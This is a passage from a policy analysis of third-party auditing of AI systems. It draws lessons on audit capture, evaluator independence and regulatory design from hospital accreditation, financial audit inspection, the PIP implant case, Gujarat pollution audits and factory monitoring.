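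The letter did not reject outside auditing in principle, but the groups wanted it done by professionals with certified expertise, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct. They also wanted clear standards by which companies, the public and courts could "evaluate and rely upon their reports". The committee drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It saw the lack of rules on who may conduct audits and how as the main obstacle to making them compulsory, and thought the two California bills would supply those rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, likewise said the bills would build missing infrastructure. Another supporter, the Omidyar Network, expected a voluntary market in which the state would set the outcomes it wanted and accredited experts would verify them.

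The Chamber objected more specifically to the seven-member commission that the bill then proposed. It doubted that seven people could judge technical standards for fields as different as medicine, finance and transport, when established standards bodies use thousands of specialists and take years to reach agreement. The agency that took over the commission's work will face the same shortage of expertise. TechNet, one of the letter's signatories, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own frameworks, and that companies might face incompatible versions of best practice.

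People who favour auditing also concede that the field is immature. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, from audits of a single system over a limited time to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They want the number of auditors to grow rapidly, with credible oversight of their work. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from that growth, but this work also gives them first-hand knowledge of the present limits.

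Demand from new laws may well produce more auditors, as supporters hope, but it could produce careless auditors as quickly as careful ones. A regulator could therefore decide case by case, accepting an accredited laboratory's count of failures where a tested method exists and keeping its own inspections where none does. American hospitals provide unusually direct evidence on whether accreditation improves the findings.

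### What Medicare's private inspectors missed

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can show that it meets them through inspection by a state agency or accreditation by a private organisation approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS "deems" an accredited hospital to meet the conditions, and state inspectors stop making routine visits. Here the private organisation accredits the hospital, and CMS's approval of that organisation is the equivalent of accrediting an auditor.

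Deemed status is close to a presumption that a clean finding is correct. According to CMS (2026), the organisations it approves inspect more than 9,000 healthcare providers a year. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress* (2025) shows that they oversaw 82% of Medicare's hospitals in 2021.

CMS used to test the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of facilities for a second full inspection within 60 days. The state inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. If they found a serious deficiency, meaning that the facility failed an entire Medicare condition, and the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable, CMS counted the accreditor as having missed it. The table gives results for fiscal year 2019, the last full year before the pandemic. The final column is calculated from CMS's counts.

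| Facility | State inspections | With serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed at least one | CMS's "disparity rate" | Share of deficient facilities with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
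| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |

Accreditors missed a serious problem in seven of the eight home health agencies where state inspectors found one. CMS's disparity rate divides the misses by every facility inspected, including those where state inspectors found nothing serious. For home health agencies the rate was 8%, far lower than for hospitals, mainly because few agencies had serious problems. CMS attributes this largely to care taking place in patients' homes, where there is no building to inspect. The 8% is relevant to a patient choosing an accredited agency, but a regulator judging how well accreditors detect problems should give more weight to the seven misses out of eight.

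These comparisons don't prove that the accreditors were wrong every time. CMS assumed that anything the state found had been there when the accreditor visited, though some problems, such as a broken fire door, can arise within 60 days. Some samples were tiny, and CMS cautions that a high disparity rate does not necessarily mean the accreditor performed poorly. The rate also doesn't account for serious problems that accreditors found and the state missed. On the other hand, CMS compared the state's serious findings with all the accreditor's findings, so a serious problem didn't count as missed if the accreditor had recorded a comparable one as minor.

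The largest hospital accreditor, The Joint Commission, missed serious health and safety problems in 31% of the 88 hospitals in its 2019 sample, and serious problems with the physical environment in 23%. The following year, before the pandemic stopped the inspections, accreditors missed a serious deficiency in 18 of the 19 hospitals that had one.

The same pattern appears in an older report, *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. It covered a sample of 500 hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission, which then had a different name. State inspectors found deficiencies in 157 of them between 2000 and 2002, and the accreditor had not identified the deficiencies in 123 of those, or 78%. The two periods are not strictly comparable, but the figures don't suggest that two decades of federal approval solved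 the problem.

In June 2026, CMS issued a rule that limits accreditors' consulting for facilities they inspect and makes their inspections more like the states'. CMS had found accreditors warning hospitals of inspection dates, against its policy, and selling consulting services to facilities, often shortly before inspecting them. Some facilities had kept their accreditation after CMS expelled them from Medicare for poor quality or safety. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations*.

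The rule also phases out the second inspections. State officials will instead observe accreditors' inspections, which the American Hospital Association says will reduce the burden on providers. Observation removes the problem of conditions changing between visits, and it can show why an inspector overlooks something. But inspectors tend to take more care when an official is watching, so CMS may no longer learn how well they usually inspect.

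AI regulators could keep the blind second test at lower cost. If the developer preserves version 4.2, a public laboratory can rerun a sample of the auditor's requests on the unchanged system months later and add some of its own. Regulators would be sensible to have this done before presuming that any auditor's clean findings are true. When state inspectors found a serious deficiency at a hospital, CMS suspended the hospital's deemed status and returned it to state supervision until it complied. An AI regulator could do the same after a failed retest.

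### A certified manufacturer that lied

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants throughout Europe under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants tested.

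Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not buying enough approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court accepted that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could sue. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found in other patients' cases that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

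Under the rules in *Schmitt*, a certificate could be valid even if nobody outside the manufacturer had checked what was in the product. Similarly, an auditor certifying an AI management system might confirm that a chatbot's developer has a careful procedure for testing safeguards, but never learn that engineers had switched a safeguard off for some customers. A regulator that treated the certificate as proof of how the chatbot behaves would be relying indirectly on the developer's word.

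The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and test samples of what they make. These duties, which manufacturers ultimately pay for, address the gap that PIP exploited. An equivalent duty for a chatbot could require the auditor to test the public version without telling the developer when.

### Who inspects the auditors?

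In American financial regulation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a public body whose main job is to inspect private auditors. Companies with publicly traded shares must have outside accountants audit their accounts, and investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rely heavily on the results. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers the audit firms, inspects a selection of their audits and publishes what it finds.

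Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that in the latest inspections, from 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they inspected at the four largest firms, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The rates were much higher at the next two largest firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%), although both had improved.

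Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these percentages don't estimate how many of a firm's audits are deficient overall. The six firms also don't represent all audit firms. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports a rate of 39% in 2024 across all the firms inspected. For audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports separately, the rate was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

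An audit counts as deficient in these rates if the auditor signed its opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence for it. The opinion may still have been right and the accounts accurate, just as an AI auditor who lost half the transcripts might still report the correct failure rate. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, says that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. By the firms' individual figures, about 39 of those audits were deficient. The single restatement is reassuring, but companies restate only the errors that someone finds, and a weak audit makes finding them less likely.

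The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, states that the violations mentioned in its inspection reports do not come from an adjudication and are not "conclusive findings" for imposing legal liability. An inspected firm also sees the report in draft and has 30 days to challenge the findings before publication.

Some of the improvement may reflect changes in the inspections rather than better audits. The SEC has recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and that chance cannot plausibly explain a fall to 8%. The PCAOB had celebrated the previous year's smaller improvement with a press release and a staff study, but published no comparable explanation this time. The post suggests that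 the board, or less probably the SEC, may have removed some findings at the firms' request, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and this is a problem for anyone relying on the figures. An AI accreditation scheme would have the same problem if its overseer stopped publishing enough detail for others to check, because a fall in the number of suspended auditors could mean either better audits or a more lenient overseer.

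### The audits of X

The EU's Digital Services Act combines compulsory private audits with a regulator that can investigate the same facts. Under Article 37, very large online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers all the platform's main duties under the Act, and the auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything less than "positive", the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. Each platform chooses its own auditor, who must have proven expertise and meet detailed independence rules, but the Act does not require accreditation.

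In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X's blue check mark misled users, because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. It also found that X's public database of advertisements was inadequate and that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The annual audit covers all three duties.

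The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before X's first annual audit was due. It had examined internal company documents and interviewed experts itself. If X's auditor had later given a positive opinion, nothing in Article 37 would have required the Commission to change its mind, and after a negative one it would still have had to prove the violations. The case is weaker evidence about the informal influence of audits, because the Commission had formed its view before there was an audit to consider.

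The Commission could be this independent because it had the staff and powers to investigate a single platform for two years. A smaller regulator that oversees hundreds of AI companies would have to rely on audits for most of them. It could still follow the Commission's example in serious or contested cases, and use audit opinions mainly to choose which companies to investigate.

### Limits in the US Constitution

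The US Constitution also limits how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours and wages for everyone else. The Court objected strongly to giving some private businesses power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

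The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet services. A private non-profit company forecasts how much the programme will need, and the FCC uses the forecast to set the rate that companies pay. The challengers argued that the FCC approved the private company's figures without real scrutiny. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, because the company worked under the FCC's rules and the FCC retained the power to decide.

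An auditor's failure count resembles that company's forecast. A federal agency could let accredited auditors test the chatbot, start from the 2% failure rate they found, and decide for itself whether the developer had broken the law. The draft Great American AI Act seems to take this approach. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a federal centre would review the licensed auditors' results and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. A law that automatically penalised a developer whenever an auditor reported a failure rate above 1% would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the auditor's finding would decide the case.

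The law is less clear on how far private bodies may go in enforcement. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private company, writes safety and anti-doping rules for American racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It also investigates and punishes violations, subject to later FTC review. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that these enforcement powers were unconstitutional because the authority could search, sanction and sue without the FTC's prior approval. Two other appeals courts rejected similar challenges, partly because the FTC could control the authority by issuing its own rules and could reconsider the authority's penalties. The Supreme Court declined to review one of those two decisions in June 2024. In June 2025 it set aside the other, along with the New Orleans decision, and told both courts to reconsider in light of the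 FCC case.

For AI audits, it is safer for the auditor to report and the agency to decide any sanction. It also helps if the agency can examine the evidence afresh, because an agency that can rerun the 500 requests keeps more of the decision than one that may overturn a finding only if it is plainly unreasonable. But a constitutional arrangement can still work badly. CMS has always had the power to overrule hospital accreditors, yet for years its own surveys showed that they missed most of the serious problems state inspectors found.

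If the agency wants to impose a fine, the developer may also have a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had accused a hedge fund manager of fraud, tried the case before one of its own judges and fined him $300,000. The Supreme Court held, by six to three, that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury trial in federal court. It reasoned that courts had traditionally imposed civil penalties meant to punish, and that the SEC's claim closely resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud.

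*Jarkesy* does not require a jury for every penalty. The Court distinguished a 1977 decision that had allowed an agency to impose fines without a jury for breaches of new workplace safety rules that had no close equivalent in older law. A federal fine for failing to hire an auditor might likewise not require a jury. A fine for lying to customers about how often the safeguard fails looks much more like the fraud claim in *Jarkesy*. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, so Illinois law would determine whether a developer could demand a jury when the state sued under SB 315.

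In a federal fraud case, the agency could use the auditor's 2% figure to decide whether to sue, but a jury would decide whether the figure was right. A presumption of Thayer's kind could probably still apply, because it would only require the developer to produce its evidence. A statute that made the auditor's figure conclusive would prevent the jury from deciding the disputed fact.

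## How far does dependence on the audited party distort findings?

An accredited laboratory may know how to test a chatbot's safeguard and still have good reasons to please the developer. Audit capture occurs when an auditor's work comes to favour the interests of the party it audits. It can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision, and the report may show no sign of it.

### How an auditor comes to depend on a developer

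Payment is the most familiar cause of distortion, because an auditor that writes an adverse report could lose next year's contract, and other developers that hear about it might choose someone more lenient. Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed research on financial auditors and on private monitors of regulatory programmes and factory conditions. They found more leniency where the monitored firm paid the monitor directly, where the two had a long relationship and where the monitor faced more competition. The finding about competition gives some reason to doubt that a bigger market of AI auditors would produce better audits.

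Consulting gives the auditor a second income to protect, and Short and Toffel found that monitors were also more lenient when they could sell the monitored firm other services. AI companies often want auditing and consulting from the same people. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's tests, try different tests of their own, or add expertise and staff to the developer's internal testing. A firm that helped design the developer's 10,000-request test would be a poor judge of whether those requests were realistic.

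Hiring between developers and auditors can affect audits. A tester who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be agreeable, and one who recently left it may be checking a former colleague's work.

An auditor who takes no money from the developer may still need its permission to see the logs or an unreleased model, and may worry about losing that access. The developer may also control publication through a contract that lets it approve the text, delay the report or keep it private. The public could then see only the findings that favor the developer, even if the auditor's work was entirely honest.

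Auditors can come to see things the client's way without noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and use it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

These channels usually operate together, so each is hard to measure alone. The best evidence concerns payment and repeat business and comes from factories in western India.

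### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a private audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test whether different incentives would make the reports more honest.

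The ordinary system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed certification, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

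The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with several parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which could not audit these plants themselves, returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days after the audit.
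- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The auditors there did not know that their readings might be repeated, and the results did not affect their pay.

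The most striking results concern particulates, the fine solids in factory smoke, which were legally limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but when the colleges re-measured, only 19% were in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year. The last two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the published estimates.

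| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, on re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over re-measurement, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting of pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | About 0.09 standard deviations |

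The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported far more plants as just below the limit than the colleges did.

Auditors reported false readings for some clean plants as well as for dirty ones. The colleges found more very low particulate readings than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one. An AI auditor in the same position, working to a failure limit of 1%, might report 4 failures in 500 requests without sending most of them. The figure would please the developer and attract little attention, but it would provide almost no evidence about the safeguard.

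Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants contributed to the overall difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

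The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had imposed one such penalty, cutting off utilities, on about one plant in ten. Honest audits would probably have had less effect in an industry whose regulator ignored them.

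### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-measurement each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all three together. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also thought some parts would fail alone. Side payments could easily undermine a higher fee if nobody checked the readings, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

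There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. The researchers had not randomised that change, so something else at the same time could have caused the rise. Auditors at ordinary plants also became more accurate when the colleges had recently re-measured one of their clients, apparently because the auditors realised that someone might check their work.

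Some audit firms in the experiment worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the new system did not get its results simply by attracting better auditors. A regulator could not have fixed the problem by certifying only reputable firms, because the firms' conduct depended on the arrangement under which they worked.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. An AI evaluator with a public profile has more to lose from fabricating a figure than a small firm selling audits below cost. Still, the audited companies in Gujarat hired their own auditors, as companies do in much private auditing and as developers might under the Illinois AI law.

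### What factory auditors find, and for whom

The effect of payment looks much smaller in audits of working conditions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for child labour, excessive hours, blocked fire exits and other breaches of the codes that international brands impose on their suppliers.

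Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. When the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand, they recorded 8% fewer, or about 5.9. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it recorded 4% fewer. The analysis compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain these results. It also accounted for the number of earlier audits, since factories tend to fix problems over time. The brands usually decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they did not base the decision on a factory's record.

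The 8% difference is small, but it compares one set of audits with another, and both may have missed a great deal. Nobody re-measured these factories, whereas in Gujarat the researchers compared the audits with independent readings. These factories also had less influence over the process than those in Gujarat, because the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit. A company that pays for an audit it can't control may get a less flattering report than one that chooses its own auditor.

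Auditors' competence mattered at least as much as who paid them. Teams recorded about 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so four more courses would roughly offset the effect of having the factory pay. Teams with longer-serving auditors also found more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference. All-female teams found 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams found 7% more. Short and colleagues suggest this may reflect how the auditors gather information and how openly factory workers, who are mostly women, talk to them.

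In a chapter written with Short and Toffel, Palmarozzo's *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (2023) examines a global clothing brand that used both its own employees and outside firms to audit suppliers. The brand's employees recorded more violations than the outside auditors did, which complicates the case for outsiders.

The chapter distinguishes shilling (covering up for the audited company) from shirking (cutting corners to save money). Independence from the audited company reduces the temptation to shill but can make shirking easier, because nobody close to the work is supervising it. The brand wanted to know the truth about its suppliers to avoid a scandal, so its employees had a reason to look hard.

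This result doesn't support trusting a developer's tests of its own model, because the brand's employees were inspecting someone else's factories. Engineers testing their own employer's chatbot are in the same position as the factory managers. A hospital chain that sent its own staff to test a chatbot before buying it would be a closer match to the brand. The chain would later bear the consequences of a missed defect, while an outside firm with a fixed fee might not.

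### Bias in honest auditors

The Gujarat auditors who copied down false readings must have known they were false. Psychologists have found a subtler bias in people trying to be accurate. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes a simulated sale of a company in which students played auditors for the two sides. Students acting for the seller valued the company about 30% higher than other groups did, although the researchers had offered a reward for the most accurate valuation.

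Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared participants' public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with one side swayed both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The private judgements were consistent with the public ones, which suggests that people believed their own biased assessments.

The students in the simulations had no professional training and no licence to lose. But they also had no long relationship with the client and no income that depended on keeping it, so the experiments could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it. The same bias can also work against a developer, since an expert whom the hospital hired to test the chatbot would be prone to favour the hospital.

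This kind of bias can arise when grading requires judgement, as it often does in AI tests. A grader who likes the developer's staff could honestly decide that a partial answer isn't a failure. A penalty for lying would have no effect on this grader, who isn't lying. It would help more to define failure before the test begins and to use graders who don't know which company made the model or who is paying. Gujarat's reforms worked on readings taken by a standard procedure, so they are weaker evidence that similar reforms would work for judgements like these.

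### The assessments of Facebook's privacy programme

Some US privacy settlements have relied on outside assessors whom the company pays. The FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, and its final order in 2012 required an independent assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook used the accounting firm PwC, whose assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

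During those two years, in December 2015, Facebook learned from a newspaper report that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about millions of its users, and asked for the data to be deleted. An app developer had collected most of it in 2014, before the period began, through a personality quiz that also gathered information about the quiz-takers' friends. The public learned the scale of the affair only in March 2018. The FTC then released a heavily redacted copy of PwC's assessment.

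PwC assessed whether a set of controls operated as Facebook had described them. The controls could have passed that test while an outside developer misused data it had already taken, so the case doesn't prove that payment influenced PwC. An assessor whom the FTC had chosen and paid could have reached the same clean finding if asked the same narrow question.

The FTC's next order, which accompanied a $5 billion penalty in 2019, dealt with both possibilities. It let the FTC approve and remove the assessor, and it required the assessor to gather and test its own evidence rather than rely mainly on assertions by Facebook's management. Facebook would still pay the assessor, but it would have less control over who did the work and what they looked at.

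### Who pays AI evaluators, and what can they publish?

Some of the best-known AI evaluators don't depend on fees from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government. METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced models, relies on donations. It said in 2025 that it had not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though developers had given it free model access and computing credits. Other evaluators are private firms that sell testing to developers.

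Free access can also make an auditor dependent on the developer. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. METR explained that it had received sensitive information, and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. The disclosure helps readers judge the evaluation, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed anything or what METR would have written without the review.

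According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, so readers may not know whether a negative finding was softened or withheld. The Frontier Model Forum describes this control more favourably, saying that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, given the risks and the assessors' qualifications. That may be sensible for improving a product, but it lets the audited party decide when an audit is worthwhile.

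Two leading developers have since promised closer scrutiny. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Within three weeks both companies had also signed the White House accord, whose provision for an external auditor is unenforceable.

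Embedded evaluators should have better access than outsiders who test a finished model for a few weeks. They could see which tests the developer abandoned and ask the engineers why. But they would also spend months with the people they were judging, the sort of relationship Short and Toffel associate with leniency. And unless a law or contract protects them, a developer that let them in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

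Anthropic had made a more detailed proposal for legislation in June 2026, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted in its analysis of SB 813. The proposal would require large developers to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The individual reviewers would also have to be free of major conflicts of interest. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted versions of its latest risk report and system cards, and could question the company and get reasonable answers.

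The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, in which it would have to say whether it disagreed with any key claims, especially about the overall level of risk, and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but would otherwise generally be free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had behaved during the review.

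These terms address control over publication well. In the invented dispute, the evaluator would have to state openly that it found 2% where the developer reported 0.2%, and the developer couldn't hold back the disagreement by calling it a draft. But the rule against keeping confidential information has the same drawback as Illinois's limits on copying and note-taking.

The proposal is less thorough about who chooses and pays the evaluator. If the developer hires the evaluator, it can presumably pick a sympathetic one and replace a difficult one. A ban on financial interests would exclude shareholders, but not necessarily a firm that depends on evaluation fees for its income. Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules, which makes the publication terms more impressive and makes it easier to understand why the proposal doesn't specify who chooses the evaluator.

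### Do the remedies work?

The Gujarat experiment provides the best evidence for not letting companies choose their own auditors, although it tested this only alongside other changes. AI regulators could not copy it exactly. Forty-two audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, and more firms wanted to take part than were needed. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of advanced AI models. If only two groups can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, choosing between them at random adds little, and both may already have worked for the developer.

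Stein and colleagues suggest appointing audit firms from a pool according to their expertise, and paying for audits with a mixture of public money and industry fees. Random assignment could still decide between equally qualified firms. The proposal rests on case studies of nine industries, but Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the audits worked, so the studies are better evidence of what governments can organise than of what improves findings.

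Pooled funding would free an auditor from worrying about whether the developer will hire it again, but the pool has to pay enough. Gujarat's reformed audit fee was nearly twice what plants ordinarily reported paying. A court should treat a low price as a warning, and ask to see the transcripts if an evaluator charges less than it would cost to send 500 requests and have people grade the replies. Pooled funding also doesn't secure access, since even an evaluator with a public grant can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or the law requires the developer to allow it. Gujarat's regulator could enforce its audit requirement by closing a plant that failed to submit an audit.

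Rotation has a mixed record, but it seems to help when the party choosing the next auditor wants accurate results. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, because each new auditor still wanted to please its clients. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of compulsory rotation of financial auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Results were better for the clothing brand in Palmarozzo's study, whose auditors were stricter when a different firm had done the previous audit. This effect went beyond the known benefit of changing the individual auditors. Outside auditors were also stricter in markets where the brand's own employees did some of the audits.

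The other restrictions have less evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These are reasonable precautions, but neither the Gujarat experiment nor the factory studies tested them. Disclosure is also limited because auditors can't disclose a bias they don't recognise.

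The obvious objection is that reputation and familiarity make auditors better. An evaluator that approved a dangerous model would badly damage its reputation, and one that has worked with a developer for years knows where to look for problems. Dismissing that evaluator after each audit would lose that knowledge.

Experienced factory auditors found more violations. Another chapter of Palmarozzo's dissertation, on audits of companies' management systems, found that auditors working remotely recorded fewer violations than those who visited, but that the gap was smaller for teams that had made more visits. Familiarity may be especially valuable for evaluators who can access a model only remotely. But auditors who returned to the same factory found slightly fewer violations. An AI evaluator could gain experience by testing many developers' models over several years, without auditing the same developer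 every time.

Reputation is harder to rely on because its effect depends on who chooses the auditor. In Gujarat, where the plants were the auditors' customers, a reputation for leniency brought in business. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first plausibly had more business at stake. Reputation rewards accuracy only if the people choosing auditors want accurate findings and can recognise them. With AI audits they rarely can, since a missed weakness in a chatbot may not come to light for years.

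A separate body could repeat some of each evaluator's tests, much as CMS used second inspections to check hospital accreditors. If it published the results for each evaluator, careful evaluators could point to their record, and developers would find it harder to explain choosing a careless one. The scoring would need to allow for chance variation. Even if a safeguard's true failure rate is exactly 2%, a test of 500 randomly chosen requests can easily find as few as 4 failures or as many as 17. A regulator should therefore judge an evaluator on the average of many repeat tests, as Gujarat did when it combined readings for several pollutants, and not cut its fee because one test found 7 failures instead of the expected 10.

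## When outside findings and the developer's account conflicted, which held up?

Medicine has the longest record of companies testing their own products while outsiders test similar ones. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane research network, drew on 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies found that the product worked 1.27 times as often, a result the reviewers rated as moderate-quality evidence. They also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. At that rate, if 60 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Too few papers compared findings about harm to show whether sponsorship made a difference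 there.

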